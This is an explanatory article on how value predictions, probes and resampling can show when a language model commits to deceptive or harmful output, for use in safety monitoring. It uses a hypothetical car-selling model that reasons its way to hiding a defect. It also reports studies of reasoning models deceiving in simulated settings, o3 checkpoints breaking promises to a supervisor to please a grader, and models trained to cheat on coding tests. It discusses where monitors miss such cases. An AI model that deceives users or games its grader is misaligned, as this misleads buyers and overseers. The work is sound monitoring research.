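# Using value predictions to find when a language model commits to a harmful output

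## Value functions and what it means for a model to be committed

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A value function predicts, from the text so far, the score the finished text will get. Value functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and developers use them mainly to train models. They may also be useful for safety monitoring. If the score records whether the finished text deceives someone, refuses a request, helps with something dangerous or breaks a rule, predicting it after every token or sentence might show when that outcome became likely and when it became hard to avoid.

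Researchers have tested most value predictors on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Most evidence on harmful outputs comes from other methods, such as generating many endings for the same unfinished text or training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity. Both lines of work use the same few definitions, but results from mathematics may not hold for harmful outputs such as deception.

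### Text as states, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states, and an agent takes an action in each one. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert (2026) uses a thermostat as an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is close to its target temperature.

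Text generation fits the same scheme. In *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to reason, the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. If the model picks the token "gearbox", the new state is the old prefix with "gearbox" added to the end. The reward is a single 1 or 0, given when the text is complete. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final response, and the prefix includes that too.

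The value function V gives, for each prefix s, the expected final reward if the same model continues from s. When the reward can only be 1 or 0, this expectation is a probability:

V(s) = P(reward = 1 | s)

If 30 of every 100 continuations of a prefix would earn the reward, the prefix has a value of 0.30. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value as the probability that the finished response will be safe. If harmful responses score 1 and safe ones score 0, the value is instead the probability of harm, although the reward used to train a model may not reflect the harm an overseer is concerned about. The value of a prefix also depends on which model continues it and how randomly that model chooses tokens.

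Nobody can calculate the true value of a long prefix, because there are too many possible continuations to add up. A value head, or critic, is a network that learns to estimate this value. Developers train it alongside the language model or on top of it, and it outputs one number at each token. After the words "The gearbox slips when the engine is cold", a head trained to predict deception might output 0.22.

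The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far such a prediction moves. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), a paper on estimating how difficult a question is for a model, gives the formula for language models. Before the end of the text, the error is the next prediction minus the current one, and at the end it is the actual reward minus the last prediction. The formula also allows for discounting later rewards, which most work on language models leaves out. A prediction that goes from 0.25 to 0.80 has a TD error of +0.55. If the last prediction was 0.95 and the text turns out harmless, with a reward of 0, the final error is −0.95.

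Other predictors use the model's internal activity. A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer and one token position, usually thousands of numbers. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden state of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at layer 21 and the most recent token. A linear probe is a classifier that learns to predict a label from hidden states. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the results. For a toy hidden state of (2, 1) and weights of (0.5, −0.2), the score is 0.8, so a deception probe with its cut-off at zero would label the text deceptive. Value heads, probes and similar predictors are all readouts, meaning they turn a prefix or a hidden state into a number.

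A common measure of a readout's quality is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest texts 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest text, so the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of deception. This matters for any definition of commitment that depends on how high a probability is.

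### Continuing freely and stopping now

A hypothetical example illustrates two probabilities that are easy to confuse. A language model answers messages for a used-car seller, and a buyer asks whether the car has any problems. The model writes five sentences of reasoning and then a reply. The outcome of interest is a reply that hides a defect.

| | Sentence of reasoning | Continuation probability | Forced-exit probability |
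|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer wants to know if anything is wrong with the car. | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | The gearbox slips when the engine is cold. | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 3 | A repair would cost more than the profit on the sale. | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | If I leave out the gearbox, he will probably buy today. | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | I will tell him the car runs perfectly. | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The continuation probability is the chance of the outcome if the model continues freely from a prefix. Researchers estimate it by sampling many continuations and counting how many end in the outcome. When harm is scored as 1, this probability equals the value function. The forced-exit probability is the chance of the outcome if someone stops the reasoning at that prefix and makes the model respond immediately. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measures this on multiple-choice questions by stopping the reasoning at an intermediate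 step and reading off the probability of each option.

After sentence 3, the chance of deception is 0.25 if the model continues freely and 0.10 if it must reply immediately. The reasoning so far contains no argument for hiding the gearbox, so an immediate reply would usually mention it, but a model that continues freely might go on to write sentence 4. After sentence 4, the chance is 0.80 if the model continues freely and 0.85 if it must reply immediately, because a model that continues might reconsider. An overseer who cut the reasoning short would therefore make deception less likely after sentence 3 but more likely after sentence 4.

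Real models show gaps at least this wide, though the measurements come from mathematics. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-32B after the first tenth of its reasoning. On 70 percent of problems, at least three quarters of free continuations reached the correct answer. Forced answers were correct on only 34 percent. In one problem, the task was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight free continuations gave −50, while the forced answer was 50. Part of the gap arises because the phrase used to force an answer is text the model would not have written at that point. Wang and Zhu prove that the gap cannot exceed the total distance between the free and forced distributions of answers.

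The forced-exit probability can also change sharply while the continuation probability barely changes. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the right answer and inserted a sentence with a false claim of an error and a wrong answer. Forced answers were then correct only 32.2 percent of the time. Free continuations still ended correct in 93.6 percent of cases, against 94.4 percent without the inserted sentence, because the model usually recovered. A monitor that relied on forced answers would have shown a large drop in accuracy when the accuracy of the final answers had hardly changed.

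The gap is not always so large. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict future events, answers forced before any reasoning matched the model's most common free answer on 67 percent of test questions. How well one probability approximates the other seems to depend on how much the reasoning changes the answer.

### Three meanings of "committed"

Researchers use "commitment" to mean several different things, and Zhou, Rong and Lin use it to mean the forced-exit probability. Most definitions place the moment of commitment at the point where a measure reaches a certain level, where it jumps, or where the outcome stops changing.

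Under a level definition, a model is committed once the probability passes a chosen level. Wang and Zhu use the earliest checkpoint at which the share of correct continuations reaches 0.75, or 0.875 for models running without extended reasoning. A physics paper, *How Path Integral Diffusion Decides a Finite Spin Glass* (2026), sets the level at 0.9, so a committed run has at most a 0.1 probability of ending elsewhere. In the car trace, the model commits at sentence 4 if the level is 0.5 or 0.75, and at sentence 5 if it is 0.9. Choosing a level means deciding how much remaining doubt to accept. Within a single run, the probability can also pass a modest level and later fall back below it.

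A jump definition identifies commitment by a large change in value between two neighbouring prefixes. In the car trace, the continuation probability rises by 0.02, 0.03, 0.55 and 0.15, so the jump is at sentence 4. The forced-exit probability also rises most there, by 0.75. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and called the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise on a set of mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That figure probably overstates how abrupt reasoning is in general, because the study left out traces in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 from start to finish. Even a trace that climbs gradually has a largest rise, so the position of that rise means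 little without its size.

Under the remaining definition, a model is committed from the first point after which the outcome no longer changes. Zhang and colleagues tracked which of two answers Qwen3-4B preferred as it wrote. They dated commitment to the first point where the model preferred its eventual answer by a clear margin and did not switch afterward. In simple arithmetic tasks, this point came an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly requires every forced answer from the point of commitment on to be correct.

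In the car trace, an honest reply is more likely through sentence 3, and a deceptive one is more likely from sentence 4 onward. If the reply does hide the defect, the likelier outcome last changed at sentence 4. Nobody could have known at sentence 4 that this change was the last, because the model might have gone on to write "No, he has a right to know", which would have changed the likelier outcome again. This definition therefore suits the study of finished texts, but a live monitor cannot apply it directly.

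All three definitions are easy to apply to the car trace because it rises so sharply. A trace that climbed through 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 would pass a level of 0.5 at sentence 3 without any large jump. A workable compromise is to define the commitment point as the first prefix after which the continuation probability passes a stated level and stays above it. For the car trace, that is sentence 4 at a level of 0.5 and sentence 5 at a level of 0.9.

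A model is committed, in this sense, when one outcome is highly probable. The word doesn't imply a plan, decision or intention. Wang and Zhu likewise describe their commitment measure as behavioural and make no claim about internal states, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat theirs as a measure of belief. Chemists use a closely related term, "committor", for the probability that a molecule starting from a given arrangement reaches one stable form before another (*A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, 2026).

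### Why a correct value has no predictable trend

A correct value process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value:

E[V(next prefix) | s] = V(s)

Zhou, Rong and Lin prove this for chains of reasoning. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, prove it for diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Both results hold because the present value is already an average over everything the model might write next.

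Suppose 100 traces have a value of 0.25 after sentence 3 of the car example. Of these, 20 continue with something like sentence 4 and move to 0.80, 30 continue with a neutral remark and move to 0.20, and 50 turn toward telling the buyer and move to 0.06. The average is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.25. If the average were 0.40, the value after sentence 3 should have been 0.40 instead of 0.25. The TD errors of a correct value function therefore average zero, even though they can be large on a single trace.

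Wang and colleagues show that each step is also an application of Bayes' rule. A new piece of text multiplies the odds of the outcome by how likely that text is in traces that end in the outcome, divided by how likely it is in traces that do not. The move from 0.25 to 0.80 raises the odds from 1:3 to 4:1, a factor of 12. This means text like sentence 4 is twelve times as common in traces that end in deception as in traces that end honestly.

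This rule does not apply to the forced-exit probability, which can rise or fall on average as the reasoning continues. Zhou, Rong and Lin show that the continuation probability minus the forced-exit probability equals the expected change in the forced-exit probability over the rest of the reasoning. After sentence 3, the forced-exit probability is 0.15 below the continuation probability, so on average it will rise by 0.15 by the end of the reasoning. Their paper is about right and wrong answers, but the proof requires only a yes-or-no outcome that the final reply determines.

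The martingale property holds for a fixed model with fixed settings, and steering the model partway through a run breaks it. A value head only estimates the true value, and Einbinder and colleagues warn that an estimate may not behave as a martingale. The property also doesn't determine how quickly a model commits, so only measurement can show whether models commit suddenly. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys show that the expected squared changes over a whole run add up to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For runs that start at 0.20, the expected total is 0.16, whether the changes happen in one sentence or are spread over hundreds.

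Of all traces that first reach a value of exactly 0.5, half still end without harm. This follows from the definition of the value, however sharply it rose to 0.5. (Of traces that jump past 0.5 to 0.80, as the car trace does, only a fifth end harmlessly.) Einbinder and colleagues derive a limit on false alarms from this. Suppose a model responds safely to a prompt 90 percent of the time. At most 20 in 100 responses can reach a value of 0.5, since more would pull the average below 90 percent safe. At most half of those 20 end safely, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off for at most 10 of the 90 safe responses, or one in nine.

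When researchers pick only traces that ended in harm, the probability of harm rises on average along those traces even if chance alone decided the outcome. Suppose we toss a fair coin three times and call the result "harm" if at least two tosses come up heads. The probability of harm starts at 0.5, and its average over all possible runs stays at 0.5. Over only the four runs that end in harm, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.625 after one toss, 0.75 after two and 1 after three. A plot of this average would show a steady approach to harm, even though the tosses are independent.

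According to Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, the average rise at the next step among runs that end in the chosen outcome equals the variance of the next value divided by the present value. Of the 100 car traces with a value of 0.25, the 25 that end in deception have an average next value of 0.57, while the average for all 100 remains 0.25.

Ecologists had the same problem when looking for warning signs of sudden collapse in lakes, reefs and fisheries. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) argues that testing a warning sign on historical collapses can mislead. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that sudden shifts picked from the record can look like evidence for warning signs even when chance alone produced them.

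The remedy is to choose the prefixes before looking at how their traces ended, or to include the harmless traces that passed through similar prefixes. Zhou, Rong and Lin took the first approach. They sampled new continuations from all 379 points at which their model first held a correct answer early in its reasoning, regardless of how the original trace ended. Further reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, only 47.9 percent of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0 percent at the other points. If they had sampled only from those 12 points, they would have estimated an average loss of about 52 points.

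## Choosing what to predict: reward, success or harm

A value gives the probability of harm only when the reward scores harm. Developers usually train value heads on the reward they use to improve the model, which may measure helpfulness, sales or passed tests. Even a perfect prediction of this reward may rise, stay level or fall as the model commits to deception, depending on how much reward deceptive endings earn compared with honest ones.

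### How deception changes expected reward

In the used-car example, let p be the continuation probability of a reply that hides the defect. Let R_d be the average reward of the deceptive endings the model might write from the current prefix, and R_h the average reward of the honest ones. The value of the prefix is then:

V = (1 − p)R_h + pR_d

Suppose the reward measures how likely the buyer is to buy, and it averages 0.4 for honest replies and 1.0 for deceptive ones. After sentence 3, p is 0.25 and V is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.55. Sentence 4 ("If I leave out the gearbox, he will probably buy today") raises p to 0.80 and V to 0.88.

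A reward for politeness might give honest and deceptive replies the same 0.7, so V would stay at 0.7 throughout, whereas a penalty for deception would make V fall. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that read images and text, gives responses to harmful requests a reward of −1 if they are unsafe and 0.6 if they are safe. If deceptive replies get −1 and honest ones get 0.6, V falls from 0.20 to −0.68 at sentence 4.

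| Sentence | p | V, sales reward (honest 0.4, deceptive 1.0) | V, politeness reward (both 0.7) | V, penalty for deception (honest 0.6, deceptive −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | −0.68 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | −0.92 |

The table holds R_h and R_d fixed, but in a real trace they change too. If p′, R_h′ and R_d′ are the quantities at the next prefix, the change in value has three parts:

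V′ − V = (p′ − p)(R_d − R_h) + (1 − p′)(R_h′ − R_h) + p′(R_d′ − R_d)

The term containing p′ − p comes from deception becoming more or less likely. The other two terms come from changes in the rewards for honest and deceptive endings. (Weighting the reward changes by p instead of p′ would divide the total slightly differently.) At sentence 4 of the sales example, the rewards do not change, so the whole rise comes from the p′ − p term, which is 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33.

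Suppose that after sentence 3 the model had instead written "The brakes and tyres are new, so I will mention them." An honest reply would be more likely to sell the car, and R_h might rise from 0.4 to 0.8 while p stayed at 0.25. V would rise by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, almost as much as at sentence 4, although the model would be no closer to lying. V can also stay the same when the model becomes more likely to lie. If p rose to 0.80 but the model had settled on a clumsy lie that many buyers would see through, R_d might fall from 1.0 to about 0.59, and V would stay at 0.55.

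### When a value curve locates commitment

Rearranging the formula gives the probability of deception:

p = (V − R_h) / (R_d − R_h)

A jump in V therefore indicates a jump in p if the two rewards differ clearly, stay roughly constant along the trace, and the observer knows which is larger. To find where p passes a given level, the observer also needs to know the value of each reward. In the sales example, V is already 0.52 at sentence 1, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off when the chance of deception was only 0.20. The right threshold would also vary between conversations. If the car's only fault were a scratch, honest replies might earn 0.9, and V would be at least 0.9 however likely the model was to lie.

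The value head's error must also be small compared with the difference between the rewards. If the rewards differ by 0.6, an error of 0.06 in V becomes an error of 0.10 in p. If they differ by only 0.06, the same error in V becomes an error of 1 in p, which is the entire range of p.

Training rewards often contain terms unrelated to the outcome. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model's value head predicts future reward, including penalties such as the KL term, which discourages the model from drifting from an earlier version of itself. When developers apply this penalty at each token, the expected remaining penalty changes as the text goes on, so V changes even if p does not.

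Other rewards combine helpfulness and harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) scores each response as r − λc, where r is its helpfulness reward, c is its harm score and λ is a weight. If c is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one, the deceptive reply in the sales example scores 0.6 − λ more than the honest one. V then rises with deception when λ is below 0.6, falls when λ is above 0.6 and doesn't change when λ equals 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the average harm score meets a set limit. That is a sensible way to control average harm, but it may put λ close to the value at which harm and helpfulness cancel.

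A penalty's strength can also vary during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies its cost penalty only when the average cost of a batch of responses exceeds a threshold. The same lie may therefore lower the training objective in one batch and have no effect on it in another.

Training directly on the outcome avoids all of these problems, because V then equals p. The remaining difficulty is deciding which endings count as deceptive.

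### Labels from judges

Researchers often use another language model as a judge. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, both to label the responses they trained their value head on and to judge how harmless the steered responses were. Any consistent mistake by this judge would affect both the training and the test, so the test results could not expose it.

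The effect of a judge's mistakes on a value curve is easy to work out if the mistakes are random. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model on human labels that called a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. On test responses from all three rounds of their project, the model agreed with the human labels 85.83 percent of the time. Suppose a judge for the car seller catches 86 percent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 14 percent of honest ones. A perfect value head trained on its verdicts would output:

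0.14 + 0.72p

This gives 0.32 after sentence 3, 0.72 after sentence 4 and 0.82 after sentence 5. The jump stays at sentence 4 but shrinks from 0.55 to 0.40. The value head's output can never exceed 0.86, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would never raise an alarm, even though the true probability reaches 0.95. More data would not help, because the value head already predicts the judge's verdicts correctly. Judge mistakes that depend on wording are worse, since they can create a jump where p is steady or hide a real one.

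Human labels are also noisy. Annotators in the study by Dai and colleagues agreed with one another 66.53 percent of the time on safety and 69.00 percent on helpfulness, but only 61.65 percent when they gave a single overall preference. Asking about harm separately thus produced more consistent labels, though annotators still disagreed about a third of the time. The cost model also learned from comparisons in which annotators had to pick the more harmful response, even when they had called both safe. Its score therefore partly reflects small differences between harmless responses.

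Partial compliance creates another problem, because many replies are neither fully honest nor plainly deceptive. The car seller's model might write that the gearbox "can be a little stiff". Suppose that after sentence 3, 25 of every 100 continuations lie outright, 30 contain this half-truth and 45 disclose the fault. After sentence 4, the numbers are 80, 15 and 5. The probability of deception rises from 0.25 to 0.80 if only outright lies count, and from 0.55 to 0.95 if half-truths count too. With a commitment level of 0.5, the same continuations therefore place the commitment point at sentence 4 under the narrower definition and at sentence 3 or earlier under the broader one.

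A graded label avoids a sharp cut-off. *ThinkSafe* (2026) scores text with a guard model, a classifier trained to detect unsafe text. It divides the probability that the model assigns to the word "safe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe", which gives a score between 0 and 1. But the average of a graded score is not the probability of any one event. If outright lies score 1 and half-truths 0.4, an average of 0.4 could mean that every ending is a half-truth, or that 40 percent are outright lies and the rest are honest. Predicting a separate probability for each category would preserve this difference.

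The label must also specify which text the judge reads. *One Model, Two Modes* scores the final answer alone and, when the model reasons first, also scores the reasoning and answer together. If the model considers hiding the gearbox in its reasoning and then discloses it, the response might pass under one rule and fail under the other. The paper's safety label for responses to harmful requests also covers both refusals and safety warnings, so a value head trained on that label could not predict which of the two the model would give.

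### Labels from simulated environments

Another option is to build a setting where a program can check the outcome. *SafeDojo* (2026), a system for training robots, takes its success labels from whether the simulator records the task as complete, and its harm labels from recorded collisions. For the car seller, a simulation could store a list of the car's faults and check each reply against it. The labels would be consistent and easy to produce, and nobody would need to interpret the model's tone.

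Such labels cover only what the designers chose to record. A check for the word "gearbox" would pass the reply "The gearbox is perfect", and a collision detector cannot register a near miss. How a system combines the steps also matters. *SafeDojo* averages its task reward over all steps but calculates its safety cost from the steps with the highest predicted cost. If it averaged the cost too, a brief collision could have little effect on the average over a long stretch of safe movement, just as one lie could have little effect on the average over many truthful sentences.

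Models may also behave differently in a simulation if they detect that it is a test. A value head trained on such simulations would then predict how the model behaves when it detects a test.

### Whose approval counts as success

A readout could instead predict whether the model expects to succeed. This needs no outside label, and in *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found an internal direction in a small model that tracks such confidence. But a model confident in its lie may expect to succeed as much as one confident in an honest reply. The signal's meaning therefore depends on the model's goal and on whose approval it is trying to win.

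*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied this second question through behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores the model's output. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want.

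They did so by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style, while another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They measured reward-seeking by how much more often a model used a style when the grader, rather than the other party, preferred it. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test.

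The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

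| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The method also found a larger difference in favour of the grader in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they cheated on coding tests. On short Python tasks, this difference averaged 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it was 2 points before the training and 15 after.

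To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, although a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways.

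These experiments measured what the models did, not any internal sense of success. If such a sense depends on what a model believes the grader prefers, the value formula predicts that a model that believes the grader rewards finishing would expect more reward from breaking its promise. Its estimate of success would therefore rise as it committed to doing so, whereas the opposite belief would make the estimate fall. An overseer would need to know what the model believed about its grader to interpret a rise or fall, and further training might change how much that belief mattered.

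### Separate predictions for reward and harm

Predicting reward and harm separately would let an overseer see both. *Pragma-VL* (2026) gives some evidence that merging them loses information. It compared reward models that score helpfulness and harmlessness separately with one that gives a single score. Training with the single-score model led to stock refusals of both harmful and legitimate requests.

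Several systems already train separate value predictors for different objectives. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) trains one for each objective, such as helpfulness or safety, to predict the final reward from every prefix. While the model writes, the method gives more weight to the objectives doing worst. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic with two heads, one to predict whether the finished response will stay within a safety budget and the other to predict how well it will do the task.

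Both systems combine their predictions to choose the next piece of text. In Ji and colleagues' method, a partial response keeps its task score if the safety head's output is above 0.5 and otherwise receives a large penalty. Predicted safety can therefore fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the combined score, but a further fall to 0.49 triggers the penalty. To find when a model commits to a harmful output, one would need the safety head's output rather than the combined score.

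No published study appears to have compared how the predictions of a reward critic and a harm critic change along the same traces. A comparison would need both critics to predict outcomes for the same model from the same prefixes, and an independent estimate of p. Where R_h and R_d are stable and clearly different, the two curves should jump together. A jump in only the reward curve would suggest a change in the expected reward for honest or deceptive endings, while a jump in only the harm curve would indicate a commitment that didn't show in the reward curve.

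## Measuring commitment by resampling

To check a value head or probe, researchers need an independent estimate of the continuation probability. They can get one by resampling, which means generating many continuations and counting the outcomes. Resampling is slow and takes a lot of compute, but it requires no trained predictor and no access to the model's internal activity.

### The procedure

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used resampling to find when reasoning models commit to deception. The basic procedure has five steps:

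1. Split the finished reasoning into sentences.
2. Fix the prompt and the reasoning up to the end of sentence k.
3. Have the same model, with the same settings, write M continuations from that prefix, each ending in a reply or action.
4. Label each ending as deceptive or honest.
5. Divide the number of deceptive endings by M, repeat for other values of k, and plot the results.

In the used-car example, the model might write 50 continuations after sentence 3, of which 13 hide the gearbox fault. The estimated probability of deception is then 13/50, or 0.26. If 40 of 50 continuations written after sentence 4 hide the fault, the estimate rises to 0.80, an increase of 0.54.

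### Sampling error

These counts vary by chance. If the true probability is p, the standard error of an estimate from M continuations is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / M)

The error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.071 for M = 50 and 0.16 for M = 10. A jump is the difference between two estimates, so its worst-case error is √2 times as large, or 0.10 for M = 50 and 0.22 for M = 10. The jump of 0.54 in the car example has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is very unlikely to be noise. If the count had gone from 11 to 13 between sentences 2 and 3, the rise of 0.04 would be well within the error.

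Merrill and Srivastava count a rise in the estimate as a jump only if it exceeds 0.3, which is three worst-case standard errors at M = 50. Sampling noise can still produce false jumps, especially in long traces, which have more sentence boundaries. In a trace of 60 sentences where the true probability stays at 0.5, an estimate with M = 10 would rise by more than 0.3 at about 6 percent of the 59 boundaries, producing three or four false jumps per trace. With M = 50, there would be about one false jump in every 19 such traces.

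They also measured how much less accurate the estimates are with smaller samples. For 100 short deceptive traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, they estimated the probability at every sentence from 100 continuations, then repeated the estimates with random subsets of those continuations.

| Continuations per prefix | Mean difference from the 100-sample estimate | Jumps of at least 0.3 found within one sentence |
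|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 74.0% |
| 25 | 0.058 | 88.2% |
| 50 | 0.033 | 94.4% |

The middle column understates the true error because each subset is part of the sample it is compared with. At M = 50, the subset is half of that sample, and the error against the true probability would be about 1.4 times as large, or 0.047.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how the error shrinks on multiple-choice questions as the number of continuations, M, grows. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√M, as the formula predicts, so halving the error takes four times as many continuations. With 20 continuations per point, real changes were hard to tell from noise by eye. With 1,000, the curves were smooth except for a few sharp changes.

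### Cost and adaptive search

Testing all 60 sentences of a trace with 50 continuations each takes 3,000 continuations. Merrill and Srivastava reduce this with an adaptive search. Starting from a trace that ended in deception, they test a prefix near the middle. If its estimate is above 0.5, they search the earlier half next, and otherwise the later half. This binary search takes about six tests for 60 sentences. They then find the two neighbouring tested prefixes with the largest rise in the estimate between them and test a prefix halfway between. They repeat this step eight times.

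An average trace needed 14 to 15 tested prefixes, or about 725 continuations. This is roughly a quarter of the number needed to test every prefix in a trace of 60 sentences. The whole study still generated about 91.5 billion tokens and ran for six weeks on about 24 graphics processors.

Binary search is reliable only if the probability rises more or less steadily. For example, the probability might rise to 0.8 at sentence 25, fall to 0.2 at sentence 36 and rise for good at sentence 50. The first test, at sentence 30, would give 0.8, so the search would move to the earlier half and settle on sentence 25, missing the real commitment point at sentence 50. Such reversals are common at least in mathematical reasoning, where *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that the chance of a correct answer often rises and falls strongly along a trace. Ten evenly spaced extra tests would catch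 most long reversals but require 500 more continuations.

Picking the boundary with the largest estimated rise also favours boundaries where noise inflated the estimate. Sampling new continuations on both sides of the chosen boundary gives an unbiased estimate of the rise there.

Another way to save continuations is to smooth the curve. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues split it at sudden changes and average neighbouring estimates within each segment. For one model, 30 continuations at every fourth token were then about as accurate as 100 without smoothing. At the largest jumps, however, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Testing every sixteenth token instead of every fourth also more than doubled the error near the jumps. Smoothing and wider spacing therefore save less when the goal is to locate commitment, because their savings come mostly from the flat parts of the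 curve.

### Deception in five simulated settings

Merrill and Srivastava built five settings in which a program can label each ending without a judge.

| Setting | What the model does | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Plays cards face down and claims their rank | At least one card does not match the claim |
| Maze Guide | Directs an explorer who can see only nearby squares | The recommended direction is not on a shortest path |
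| Investment Advisor | Recommends a product and earns commission | It picks the product with the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest volatility |
| Car Sales | Answers a buyer's questions about a car with known defects | It chooses to conceal the defect |
| Offer Negotiation | Responds to a job offer | It falsely claims to have a higher offer |

The study tested four open reasoning models. These were gpt-oss-20b and three R1-Distill models, which were trained on output from the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each starting situation, the researchers sampled several traces and kept one honest and one deceptive trace if both occurred. This gave 100,000 traces and about 1.46 million prefixes with an estimated probability of deception. The two traces in each pair share a prompt, so the prompt cannot explain differences between them. But the data exclude situations in which a model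 always or never deceived, and the even split between honest and deceptive traces does not reflect how often models deceive.

The table shows how many deceptive traces contained a rise of more than 0.3 between neighbouring sentences, and how many honest traces contained a fall of that size. Location is the average position of the first such change, as a percentage of the reasoning.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump up | Location | Honest traces with a jump down | Location |
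|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

Jumps toward deception usually came in the second half of the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive traces contained no detected jump. In some of these traces, the probability of deception may have started high or risen gradually, and in others the adaptive search may have missed a jump. A trace that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2, so it can end in deception without a jump but must fall a long way to end honestly. High starting probabilities could therefore explain why gpt-oss-20b had few jumps toward deception and many away from it.

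The setting mattered as much as the model. Only 2.0 percent of deceptive traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a jump in Offer Negotiation, compared with 81.8 percent of those from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Maze Guide. A monitor that looked only for jumps would miss nearly all of the 14B model's deception in Offer Negotiation. These percentages don't show how many upward jumps end in an honest reply, which an overseer would need to know before acting on a jump.

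### Checks by human readers

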